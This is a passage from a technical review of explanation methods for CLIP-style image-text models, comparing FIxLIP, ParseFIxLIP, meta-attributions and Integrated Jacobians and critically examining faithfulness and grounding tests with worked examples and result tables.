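A FIxLIP explanation is a network in which each patch and token is a node with its own value, and a positive or negative link joins each pair of nodes. Even a small example can have 1,485 links, which is too many to read in one drawing, so users have to select part of the network.

A heatmap can show the links of one chosen token or patch. Baniecki and colleagues show a photograph of an elephant with a small white bird. The token "elephant" has positive links to all the patches that contain the elephant, while "white" and "bird" link to the one patch that contains the bird. "Bird" has a negative value of its own, so removing it might raise the score.

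Another option is to search the network for groups of features with a high or low total. The search starts from one feature and repeatedly adds the one that most raises or lowers the surrogate's prediction. In the same photograph, a group of seven features describing the elephant raises the score, and a group of four describing the bird could slightly lower it. The search is greedy, so it may miss the best group. With 226 features, it can take a few minutes to cover every group size.

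Links between image patches can reveal effects that a table of words and patches would not show. In a photograph of a clock with a sign, the ViT-B/16 model has a strong link between two patches that show parts of the same printed word. One of those patches also has a strong link to the token "town". Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the two patches and the token may form a three-way interaction. FIxLIP can give only indirect evidence of this because its surrogate includes no interactions larger than pairs.

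### ParseFIxLIP: hiding whole phrases

FIxLIP's units are tokens, which often aren't meaningful on their own. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) studies this problem in BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images. Its tokeniser splits "saddle embolus", a blood clot lodged where the main artery to the lungs divides, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Random masking can hide "dle" and leave "sad", which gives the text encoder a misleading caption. The extra fragments also create more pairs, so the same number of masks has to determine more terms.

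Their method, ParseFIxLIP, groups the tokens before the game begins and hides or shows each group as a whole. The image patches and the rest of FIxLIP stay the same. Rymarski and colleagues compare four ways to form the groups:

- *Raw* keeps every token separate, as in ordinary FIxLIP.
- *Words* joins the fragments of each word.
- *Noun chunks* joins the words of each noun phrase, such as "the right kidney", and leaves other words separate.
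- *Smart depth* uses a dependency parser, a program that identifies which words modify which others, and repeatedly joins each main word with its modifiers.

For the caption "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the raw version spreads importance over the fragments and gives considerable weight to "angiogram", the type of scan. Joining fragments into words still leaves "saddle" and "embolus" as separate units. Smart depth treats "saddle embolus" as one unit and concentrates the explanation on it. It reduces captions of more than 30 words to fewer than 15 units.

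Grouping also solves part of the "hot dog" problem. If "hot dog" is one unit, the three-way effect becomes a pairwise effect between that unit and the sausage patch. FIxLIP then assigns all of c to that pair for any value of p, without compensating negative terms.

When words are grouped, the method can't separate their individual contributions. Rymarski and colleagues show that treating "the right kidney" as one phrase assigns importance to the correct kidney, whereas scoring the words separately doesn't distinguish it from the left one. But the phrase's score doesn't show how much "right" contributed. To find out whether the model uses that word, a user would have to keep it separate or compare the result with that for a caption about the left kidney.

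The parser groups words by grammar alone, so its phrases may not match the units BiomedCLIP uses to process text. In the tests, grouping improved the fit on short captions, but on long ones raw tokens did slightly better at finding the parts that change the score. Rymarski and colleagues attribute this to the model's scattered reliance on background noise and adverbs, which grouping is designed to smooth over. If they are right, the grouped explanation is cleaner but omits some of what the model relies on.

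### Meta-attributions: how one feature changes another's saliency

Meta-attributions measure how hiding one feature changes the saliency of another, whereas FIxLIP measures how hiding features changes the score. For example, in the 2026 extension of Grad-ECLIP, Baniecki and colleagues hide words in the caption and compare the resulting saliency maps. In the patch-word example, removing the patch lowers the score by 0.18 when the word is visible and by 0 when it is hidden. If the saliency map measures this drop, hiding the word reduces the patch's saliency from 0.18 to 0, so the word's meta-attribution for the patch is 0.18.

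With more features, the word's effect depends on what else is visible. The general definition keeps the target feature i visible and treats all the other features as players in a game whose value is i's saliency. The meta-attribution of feature j for i is j's Shapley value in this game. The saliency i has when all the other features are hidden counts as i's own effect. This effect and the meta-attributions of all the other features add up to i's original saliency.

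Keeping i visible avoids the leakage that affects Integrated Hessians. For the earlier function x₁ + x₁·x₂² at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 10, Integrated Hessians assigned 4 to x₂ alone. Meta-attributions give x₂ no effect of its own, whichever first-order method they start from:

| First-order method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Effect of x₂ on x₁'s saliency | Effect of x₁ on x₂'s saliency | Total |
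|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

The Shapley version is symmetric, and its two directions add up to the Shapley-Taylor score for the pair. Gradient-based versions can give a different score in each direction. The last row also shows that meta-attributions have the same faults as the method they extend. Gradient times input doesn't divide the output correctly, so its meta-attributions don't either.

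For CLIP, the players are the tokens and the targets are the patches. The image stays the same, so the map for each subset of the caption needs only another run of the text encoder and, for a gradient-based map, a backward pass through part of the image encoder. Baniecki and colleagues report computational requirements comparable to those of first-order methods, but their test captions named at most four objects. The number of maps doubles with each token and reaches 4,096 for 12 tokens. Baniecki and colleagues recommend sampling the subsets for 20 or more features.

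The approach works with any first-order method that runs on masked inputs. Besides Grad-ECLIP, Baniecki and colleagues extended MaskCLIP, which compares a vector for each patch with the caption vector, and the attention maps of Chefer and colleagues. They also adapted all three methods to SigLIP 2, which has no class token. They left out MaskCLIP's meta-attributions for the largest MetaCLIP 2 model because MaskCLIP's own maps for that model were uninterpretable.

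The same game can also score three features together by measuring how two tokens jointly change a patch's saliency. In a photograph of two dogs, the fragment "york" matched both, but "york" and "shire" together matched only the Yorkshire terrier. FIxLIP could at best spread such a three-feature effect over several pairs.

### How masking compares with gradients

Exact FIxLIP and Integrated Jacobians both score a word-patch pair by multiplying the patch's vector by the token's vector. FIxLIP computes these vectors by averaging over masks, while Integrated Jacobians computes them from derivatives. The table compares these methods with the Grad-ECLIP version of meta-attributions for a 12-token caption. The FIxLIP entries are for 49 patches.

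| | Integrated Jacobians | FIxLIP | Meta-attributions with Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Derivatives and hidden vectors | Output vectors for masked inputs | Derivatives, hidden vectors and masked captions |
| Main computation | 25,600 gradient calculations per encoder, through the last layers | About 5,900 image and 355 caption encodings | 4,096 saliency maps |
| Effects scored | Word-patch pairs | Single features and all pairs | Word-patch pairs |
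| Artificial inputs | Hidden vectors between the reference and the input | Images and captions with parts missing | Captions with words missing |

FIxLIP needs the least access to the model. It could explain a model behind an online service that returns only scores, but it would have to use the slower estimator and remove words from the text instead of changing the attention mask. Integrated Jacobians needs the model's code and enough memory for the model's derivatives. When Baniecki and colleagues ran the published code for Integrated Jacobians on ViT-B/16, it ran out of memory for captions longer than 24 tokens. FIxLIP avoids that problem but takes thousands of complete encoder runs, and its results vary slightly with the random masks, whereas Integrated Jacobians gives the same result every time.

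The extra terms in FIxLIP make its pair scores harder to compare with those of Integrated Jacobians. For the "hot dog" effect, Integrated Jacobians assigns c/2 to each of the two word-patch pairs, for a total of c. At p = 0.7, FIxLIP assigns 0.7c to each of these pairs and another 0.7c to the pair of words, then offsets the excess with negative single-feature terms. The word-patch pairs alone add up to 1.4c, so a user has to include all of FIxLIP's terms to predict a score.

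All three methods rely on kinds of input that were absent from CLIP's training. FIxLIP removes patches, which leaves an image full of blank squares, and the value of p determines how many. Integrated Jacobians uses no masks but differentiates the encoder at hidden vectors partway between those of a black image and those of the photograph, and these may not correspond to any real image. Grad-ECLIP meta-attributions alter only the caption. Baniecki and colleagues repeated their multi-object tests with three ways of hiding words: deleting them, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a filler. The results changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice made little difference for the captions tested, which were short lists of objects. In a full sentence, however, deleting a word such as "without" or "left" can change what the rest means.

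## Faithfulness: do the attributions predict how the score changes?

An explanation is faithful if it predicts what the model does when its input changes. Suppose a pair attribution gives a high value to the word "ball" paired with the patches that show the ball. If the attribution is faithful, hiding those patches should lower CLIP's score, and the drop should be larger when the caption contains "ball" than when it doesn't. Sarpong and Commey note that such tests need no human annotation, since they only compare the explanation with the model's outputs.

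Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a person expects. FIxLIP's link between "doll" and a printed "dollar" looks like a mistake, but it may describe CLIP accurately. A heatmap that covers the ball looks right even if the score depends mostly on the grass around it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, warn of confirmation bias in reading attribution maps, because an explanation can make sense to people and still misrepresent the model.

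### Deleting and inserting one input at a time

Moeller and colleagues ran the same kind of deletion and insertion tests that Zhao and colleagues used for Grad-ECLIP, but on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs with captions, and with CLIP's similarity score in place of classification accuracy. They changed one input at a time. In the image tests they removed or added patches while the caption stayed whole, and in the text tests they removed or added tokens while the image stayed whole. They summarised each curve by the area under it. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

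| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| ITSM-hidden | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| ITSM | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
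| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On images, only Integrated Jacobians clearly beats a random order, with a deletion area 20% smaller and an insertion area 19% larger. Interaction-CAM, the one-step version of the same formula, does no better than chance, so averaging derivatives along a path from a real reference input makes a large difference. ITSM, which multiplies the final patch and token vectors, does worse than chance in both image tests, so the patches it ranks highest matter less to the score than the average patch. This fits the earlier point that OpenAI's CLIP never uses those final patch vectors to compute its score.

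On text, InteractionLIME is level with Integrated Jacobians. On a second model, a LAION-trained CLIP that Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned on COCO, it is slightly ahead, scoring 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion. On images, Integrated Jacobians leads by more than before. Its deletion area is 65.94, against 83.43 for InteractionLIME and 85.04 for a random order, and its insertion area is 113.35, against 86.48 and 85.18.

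Moeller and colleagues suspect that InteractionLIME does poorly on images because there are many more patches than tokens. Their sample size supports this explanation, since they fitted the surrogate to 1,000 masked inputs, but a ten-token caption and 196 patches require 1,960 pair weights. FIxLIP typically uses about two million scores. The weak image results may therefore be due more to the small number of masked inputs than to masking in general.

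### Do these tests check the pairs?

An image deletion test needs one number per patch to decide which patch to remove first. When the whole caption is kept, the natural choice is the patch's total attribution over all tokens. For Integrated Jacobians, these totals form an ordinary saliency map, so the test does not depend on how each total is split among the tokens.

The matched and crossed tables from the discussion of saliency maps pair "ball" with different regions but have the same column totals. If a model works in the matched way and an explanation returns the crossed table, the image test still removes the regions in the right order and the explanation gets full marks. Even randomly shuffling each patch's values among the words would not change the result.

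The text tests also check the totals for the words, but most of the table remains unchecked. For 49 patches and six tokens, the explanation consists of 294 numbers, while the four tests depend on the order of the 49 patch totals and the order of the six token totals. A good result therefore shows only that the method produces good saliency maps, although a bad one would be evidence against the pair values, since wrong totals imply wrong entries. First-order methods such as Grad-ECLIP could be compared fairly on these tests, but Moeller and colleagues' comparison doesn't include any.

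Testing the pair values requires changing both the image and the caption. A researcher could hide the patches with the highest values for "ball" and measure the drop in the score twice, once with "ball" in the caption and once with it masked. If the pair values are right, the two drops should differ a lot for these patches and only a little for patches that matter only to "dog".

### Masking the image and the caption together

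The test that Baniecki and colleagues designed for FIxLIP comes closer to this. It treats patches and tokens as one pool of features. For every size k, the explanation has to name the set of k features that should give the highest score and the set that should give the lowest. The model then scores both sets. Adding up the differences over all sizes gives the area between the insertion and deletion curves:

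Σ_k [v(best set of size k) − v(worst set of size k)]

Here v is the model's actual score with everything outside the set hidden. A random explanation gets an area of about zero.

The simplified encoder shows why pairs matter in this test. Suppose the model follows the matched table, so "dog" and region D together add 0.2, "ball" and region B together add 0.1, and nothing else affects the score. Any single visible feature then scores 0 and all four score 0.3, so the choice of features changes the score only when two or three are visible.

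- With the correct pair table, the best set of two is "dog" with D, which scores 0.2. The worst is a set without a match, such as "dog" with "ball", which scores 0. For sets of three, the best and worst scores are 0.2 and 0.1. The area is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.
- A first-order explanation would give "dog" and D 0.1 each, and "ball" and B 0.05 each. It finds the same best sets, but its worst set of two is the two lowest features, "ball" and B. They match, so they score 0.1 instead of 0, and the area falls to 0.2.
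- With the crossed table, several sets of two tie for best and worst. Choosing among them at random gives an average area of about 0.13.

The joint test can therefore tell the crossed table from the matched one, which the image deletion test could not.

In a first-order explanation, each best set contains the previous one plus one more feature. With pairs, a larger best set can leave out features that a smaller one contained. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, a small set contains the word "child" and the patches of a child's face, but a larger set instead contains "man", "pizza" and the matching parts of the image. FIxLIP uses a greedy search to pick the sets for real inputs.

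Baniecki and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 image-caption pairs from COCO with CLIP ViT-B/32. They rescaled each curve so that the complete input scores 100% and the fully masked input 0%. FIxLIP had a larger area than both Grad-ECLIP and Integrated Jacobians. It identified features whose removal sharply lowered the score and features whose removal raised it, which the gradient-based methods did not identify. FIxLIP's results were weaker on ViT-B/16, which has four times as many patches. Integrated Jacobians is missing from the ViT-B/16 comparison because its code ran out of memory on longer captions, although ViT-B/16 is the version Moeller and colleagues used in their tests of the OpenAI model.

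### Predicting the score of random masks

The area between the curves depends only on extreme sets, but Baniecki and colleagues' other measure, the p-faithfulness correlation, covers ordinary ones. They draw 1,000 random masks for each input, leaving each feature visible with probability p. For each mask, they record the model's score and the explanation's prediction, which is the sum of the values for all visible features and pairs. The measure is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the explanation puts the masked inputs in the same order as the model's scores and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They use ranks because the values from other methods are not on the same scale as the score.

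On the same 1,000 COCO pairs, the other methods, including Integrated Jacobians, reached correlations of about 0.5. FIxLIP did better at all three values of p, at least when it was fitted with the same p as the test. Baniecki and colleagues call the other explanations unfaithful, but a correlation of 0.5 means they still contain some information about the score.

They say Integrated Jacobians does poorly because it leaves out the effects of single features and of pairs within the caption or within the image. In the earlier dog example, it accounts for only six of the 11 points by which the photograph and the caption raise the score. When a random mask hides half of the caption, part of the change in the score comes from effects the method isn't designed to measure.

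This explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. If it is right, a low correlation shows only that the values for the pairs are not enough to predict a score, not that they are wrong. A fairer test would remove the other effects from the model's score too, by calculating the mixed difference for each masked image and caption and comparing it with the sum of the values for the visible token-patch pairs. This would also allow a fairer comparison between FIxLIP's cross-modal values and those of Integrated Jacobians.

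The methods also differ in how they represent a removed patch. FIxLIP and the test both blank the pixels, whereas Integrated Jacobians works with hidden vectors. Some of Integrated Jacobians' errors could come from this difference rather than from the missing terms.

FIxLIP has a further advantage because the test measures almost exactly what the method optimises. Its predictions are tested on new masks from the same distribution as those it was fitted to. A good result shows that the fit generalises to new masks from that distribution, and that single features and pairs capture much of CLIP's behaviour under masking. It doesn't show that FIxLIP would outperform the other method on a test that neither had optimised for. The area between the curves is a slightly more independent measure because it uses extreme sets, but features are hidden in the same way. Outside CLIP, *For Those Who Believe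 in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the difference between the insertion and deletion areas.

The choice of test inputs also limits the results. Baniecki and colleagues used the 1,000 image-caption pairs that the models scored highest. Users may most need an explanation when a wrong caption gets a fairly high score or a correct one gets a low score, and the experiment provides little evidence about such cases.

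No comparable evidence exists yet for meta-attributions on CLIP. Baniecki and colleagues compared them with FIxLIP and Integrated Jacobians only on how well each method locates objects. For their separate experiments on language models, they acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness tests, such as insertion and deletion curves for pairs of tokens.

### Does grouping words improve the fit?

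Rymarski and colleagues tested whether FIxLIP predicts scores better when it hides whole words or phrases instead of single tokens. They used BiomedCLIP and radiology images from the ROCOv2 dataset. On 128 short captions, the two versions that group phrases had median Spearman correlations close to 0.9, higher than the version with separate tokens.

They also measured adjusted R². Ordinary R² is the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The adjusted version subtracts a penalty for the number of terms in the surrogate:

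adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of masked inputs and k the number of terms. The penalty can be large. If two surrogates both have an R² of 0.6 on 200 masks, one with 15 terms gets an adjusted R² of 0.57 and one with 70 terms gets 0.38.

On short captions, explanations that grouped tokens into phrases had median adjusted R² values above 0.7. On captions of more than 30 words, with 50,000 masks per explanation, ordinary R² was similar across the versions, although the differences were statistically significant. Adjusted R² was much higher with grouping, and for two captions it was below zero when tokens were kept separate. Much of grouping's advantage on long captions therefore comes from adjusted R²'s penalty for extra terms. The grouped explanations predicted scores about as well with fewer terms, which makes them easier to read but not more faithful.

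Grouped explanations also have an easier task, because they only predict scores for inputs in which each phrase is completely visible or completely hidden. For example, they don't predict BiomedCLIP's score when "sad" is visible but "dle" is hidden.

The area between the curves gave a mixed result. On short captions, the grouping based on a dependency parser scored 0.79 (±0.41) and separate tokens scored 0.73 (±0.34), a small difference given how much the results varied between captions. On long captions, separate tokens did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues say this higher score is slightly inflated because it reflects the model's reliance on adverbs and background noise. But leaving out the adverbs and noise makes an explanation more plausible to a radiologist without making it more faithful to the model.

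### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

A weakness of all these tests is that removing a patch may lower the score either because the model loses useful information or because the altered image is unlike any in its training data.

Researchers have raised this objection to deletion tests for years, and *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempts to fix the tests. One test, ROAR, retrains the model on images with the features removed, so that blank areas are no longer new to it. The work behind a later test, ROAD, showed that the shape of the removed area can reveal what was there. ROAD fills the area with estimated pixels instead of retraining the model. Retraining is poorly suited to explaining an existing CLIP model, because the explanation would then describe a different model.

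Picard and colleagues measured how much the replacement value matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on image classifiers, replacing the deleted pixels with zeros, noise, average colours, blurred content and other fillers. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed considerably with the filler. The ranking in the insertion test was more stable, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the model's normal data. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images still close to that data. If CLIP behaves similarly, the deletion results for Integrated Jacobians deserve more weight than the insertion results.

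The problem exists even for linear models. For the function 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 4, so x₂ looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂, which makes x₁ look more important. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods when the filler is zero, while plain gradients are among the best when it is uniform noise. Which attribution method wins a deletion test can therefore depend on the filler. This matters for FIxLIP because the method and its test use the same filler.

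Choosing a better filler doesn't fully solve the problem. Among the standard fillers that Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. With most of the fillers, the classifiers still confidently predicted a class when the filler covered the entire image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a deletion test checks only the output, so a masked image could reach a similar score through different internal computations. It also reports that optimising the insertion curve directly could produce high confidence even from black inputs with no content.

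### Lighter masks

FIxLIP addresses the objection by hiding fewer features. As intended, p = 0.7 gave better results in the half of the deletion curve where most of the input was still present, and p = 0.3 did better in the other half.

Baniecki and colleagues also tested explanations on masks drawn with a different p from the one used for fitting. FIxLIP fitted at 0.7 and tested at 0.3 did much better than FIxLIP fitted at 0.3 and tested at 0.7. They take this as support for higher values of p. But the two explanations were tested on different masks, and one set may be harder to predict. Testing both on the same masks would avoid this problem but give an advantage to the explanation fitted at the p used to draw them.

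A higher p weakens the objection by making the inputs less strange, but the results still describe how CLIP scores damaged inputs. It helps the area between the curves even less, because that measure covers sets of every size, including those that leave the input nearly empty.

### Hard negative captions

Moeller and colleagues avoided masks by replacing one object in a correct caption with a different but reasonable one, for example turning "a dog with a red ball" into "a cat with a red ball". The new caption, called a hard negative, is wrong for the image but still an ordinary sentence of the kind CLIP saw in training.

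They made 100 such pairs by hand from COCO and generated others automatically from HNC, a dataset whose captions follow a subject-predicate-object template. For each pair, they measured how much CLIP's score changed and how much the attribution between the object's word and the box around that object changed. In the example, the change in attribution is the difference between the attribution for "dog" and the dog's box and the attribution for "cat" and the same box.

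| | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Score fell | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Attribution fell | 95.2% | 74.1% |

This experiment tests whether the attributions place a change in score at the right word and region, which the deletion tests could not do. The attributions add up to the mixed difference, so any part of the drop that depends on the photograph must appear somewhere among them, but it could appear at the wrong word or in the background. On COCO, the value for the replaced word and the correct region nearly always fell, which suggests that Integrated Jacobians puts at least some of the change in the right place.

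The HNC results are weaker. The score fell in 89.1% of pairs, but the attribution fell in only 74.1%, so in at least 15% of pairs the score fell and the attribution didn't. In those cases, a user looking at the object's word and box would not have seen why the caption scored lower.

The percentages also count only the direction of each change. In a faithful explanation, attribution should drop more where the score drops more, but the percentages don't measure that. Moeller and colleagues report the experiment only for Integrated Jacobians, so it is unclear whether FIxLIP or even a simple product of patch and token vectors would do as well. They say their attributions shouldn't be treated as guaranteed to be faithful explanations.

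Hard negative captions answer the objection only for replacing an object in the text. The equivalent for images would be to replace the dog in the photograph with a cat and leave everything else unchanged. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* does something similar for video by regenerating the input without the content that the explanation highlights. But regenerated images can raise the same objection, because a generative model may fill the gap with something that is also unlike the training data.

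## Grounding: do the attributions fall on the object named?

A grounding test compares an explanation with boxes that people have drawn around objects. If a caption mentions a ball, the test measures how much of the attribution for "ball" lies inside the box around the ball. Because the test uses the pair values for one word, it can catch errors that image deletion misses. For example, the crossed table from the earlier example would fail because it links "ball" to the dog, even though its patch totals are right.

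However, a bounding box shows where the object is, not which parts of the image the model used. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore treats the best-known test of this kind, the pointing game, as a measure of plausibility, while Baniecki and colleagues describe it as a measure of faithfulness. What a low score means depends on which description is right.

### Point Game accuracy and energy

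In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the object's bounding box. Moeller and colleagues call the share of hits Point Game accuracy. They also measure Point Game energy, the share of the positive attribution that lies inside the box. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes both measures for ordinary saliency maps.

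Suppose an image has nine patches and the ball's box covers the two in bold. These are the attributions for "ball":

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | **4** | **1** |

The highest value, 4, is inside the box, so this is a hit. The box contains 5 of the 10 points, so the energy is 50%. If the two patches in the box had 3 points each, the central patch had 4, and the rest had none, the energy would rise to 60%. But the highest value would then be outside the box, so this would be a miss.

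Both measures are easier to satisfy for large objects. In this image, a patch chosen at random would fall inside a two-patch box 22% of the time and a six-patch box 67% of the time.

Moeller and colleagues chose these measures because they need no threshold. A common alternative, intersection over union, requires a cutoff to turn the heatmap into a region. Results from different studies may still not be comparable. For example, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) used a version of the pointing game with a tolerance of 15 pixels, which counts near misses as hits.

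### Integrated Jacobians against its rivals

Moeller and colleagues tested about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 500 from HNC and 8,000 from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs in which annotators linked phrases to boxes. They counted an object only if no other object of its class appeared in the image and its box was larger than one patch. The test therefore doesn't cover harder cases, such as finding the right dog among three.

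These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, in percent. Energy is the median over all objects.

| Method | COCO accuracy | COCO energy | Flickr30k accuracy | Flickr30k energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 64.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| ITSM-hidden | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| ITSM | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 19.5 |

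Integrated Jacobians leads the other methods by more than 20 points in every column. On HNC, where Moeller and colleagues report no results for the other methods, it reaches an accuracy of 65.0% and a median energy of 57.0%. It also does well on OpenAI's ResNet-50, a convolutional model, with a COCO accuracy of 76.9%, so its success isn't limited to vision transformers.

The results don't include a chance level, which would depend on the size of the boxes, so it is hard to say whether ITSM's 21.4% is better than pointing at random.

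Interaction-CAM did no better than a random order in the image deletion test, but in the grounding test its highest-scoring patch was inside the box more than half the time. Although the two tests use different parts of its output, this contrast is a reason not to treat a good grounding score as evidence of faithfulness.

### Training data and fine-tuning

The scores also vary between models. Moeller and colleagues applied Integrated Jacobians to models of similar size trained on different collections of web images and captions. They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on COCO's training photographs and captions, using the ordinary contrastive loss and no boxes.

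| Original training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 | 43.0 | 57.7 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 | 38.5 | 72.4 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 | 44.2 | 57.5 |

Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's model was much more accurate than the LAION model. Afterwards, the LAION model was about as accurate as OpenAI's, although its training included no information about where objects were. In one photograph, the original LAION model gave a surfboard a negative attribution for the word "surfboard", but the fine-tuned model clearly identified it.

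Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original models generalise poorly outside their training data and seem to need explicit exposure to some kinds of object. Caption style may be another reason. COCO captions use plain sentences to describe what is visible, while web captions often don't, so fine-tuning may have trained the models to match each noun to something in the picture.

Grounding also varied widely between classes. For the LAION model before fine-tuning, mean energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and cell phones and baseball bats were near the bottom. Fine-tuning improved grounding for most classes, with the largest gains for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks.

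Some of the gap between 0.92 and 0.07 may come from the size of the boxes, so this ranking is not simply a list of which objects the model can recognize. Sheep and elephants are bulky and fill most of their boxes. Snowboards and baseball bats are thin, often small in the photograph, and almost always appear with a person and a typical setting.

### Where the attributions miss

To find out what goes wrong, Moeller and colleagues collected COCO objects with an energy below 0.2. This gave about 200 image-caption pairs for each of three models (OpenAI, LAION and DFN), which they sorted into five types:

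- *Correlated scenes*: the attribution covers things that usually appear with the object, as in bathrooms, offices and sports grounds.
- *Overshoot*: the attribution spills over the edge of the box.
- *Hidden objects*: something covers the object, or only part of it is in view.
- *Misidentification*: the attribution falls on the wrong object.
- *Unusual scenes*: the photograph is difficult or strange.

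Correlated scenes made up about half of the failures in all three models. Overshoot is the least serious type, since it may only mean that the attribution and the annotation put an object's edge in slightly different places. This spread into the surroundings also explains many middling scores. In one of Moeller and colleagues' examples, the attribution extends beyond the object's box to the tennis court.

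### Several photographs in one grid

Baniecki and colleagues designed a different test, pointing game recognition, to check whether an explanation can distinguish several objects. They arrange four photographs in a grid, such as a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, and pair it with a text that names one to four of them. A word and a patch form a correct pair if the patch is in the photograph of the object the word names. The score is the sum of the absolute values of attributions with the right sign, positive for correct pairs and negative for incorrect ones, divided by the sum of all absolute values.

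Suppose the text is "goldfish husky" and, for simplicity, each photograph is a single patch:

| | Goldfish photo | Husky photo | Pizza photo | Tractor photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goldfish" | 6 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "husky" | −1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

The correct pairs add 6 + 5 = 11 to the numerator, and the four negative values on incorrect pairs add 4. The two positive values on incorrect pairs, 1 and 2, add nothing to it. The score is 15/18, or about 0.83.

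Baniecki and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes, which gave 500 grids for each number of named objects. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
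| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

First-order methods score lower as the text names more objects, and arithmetic explains most of the decline. A saliency map uses the same patch values for every word. If none of these values is negative and the text names all four objects, each word's score is the share of the map that falls on its object's photograph. The four shares add up to the whole map, so they average 0.25 however well the map finds the objects. The average can't exceed 0.5 with two objects or a third with three, and Grad-ECLIP's scores of 0.45 and 0.33 are close to those limits. Baniecki and colleagues fairly call the test a sanity check, since it confirms that first-order maps lack information about pairs but provides little evidence about their quality as maps.

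Among second-order methods, Integrated Jacobians scores highest when the text names two or more objects, but FIxLIP scores higher when it names only one. On ViT-B/16 with four objects, Integrated Jacobians scores 0.87 and the best version of FIxLIP scores 0.81.

Baniecki and colleagues give 0.25 as the score of a random explanation, which is correct if the explanation gives every pair the same positive value. If the signs were random, about half of the total would count as correct, because any value can be right or wrong depending on its sign. So 0.5 is the more useful baseline for methods that produce negative values.

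### SigLIP 2 and meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues also used recognition to compare models, with FIxLIP as the explanation method. At the ViT-B/32 size and with four objects, CLIP scored 0.85 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.89. At ViT-B/16, CLIP scored 0.82 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.87. At ViT-L/16, SigLIP 2 and the original SigLIP scored about the same, at 0.85 and 0.84.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude that SigLIP 2 "can be more faithfully explained" than CLIP. The result could equally mean that SigLIP 2 matches words to regions better, which would be unsurprising because its training included phrases paired with bounding boxes. They also tested the models on slightly different games, leaving out those with "goldfish" or "ipod" for SigLIP because its tokeniser splits each of these words into several tokens.

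In 2026, Baniecki and colleagues repeated the test for meta-attributions, the method that measures how hiding words changes a saliency map. They used a partly different set of classes. These are the scores with four objects:

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP 2 ViT-H/14 | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, meta-attributions | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
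| Chefer and colleagues, meta-attributions | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MaskCLIP, meta-attributions | 0.89 | – | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
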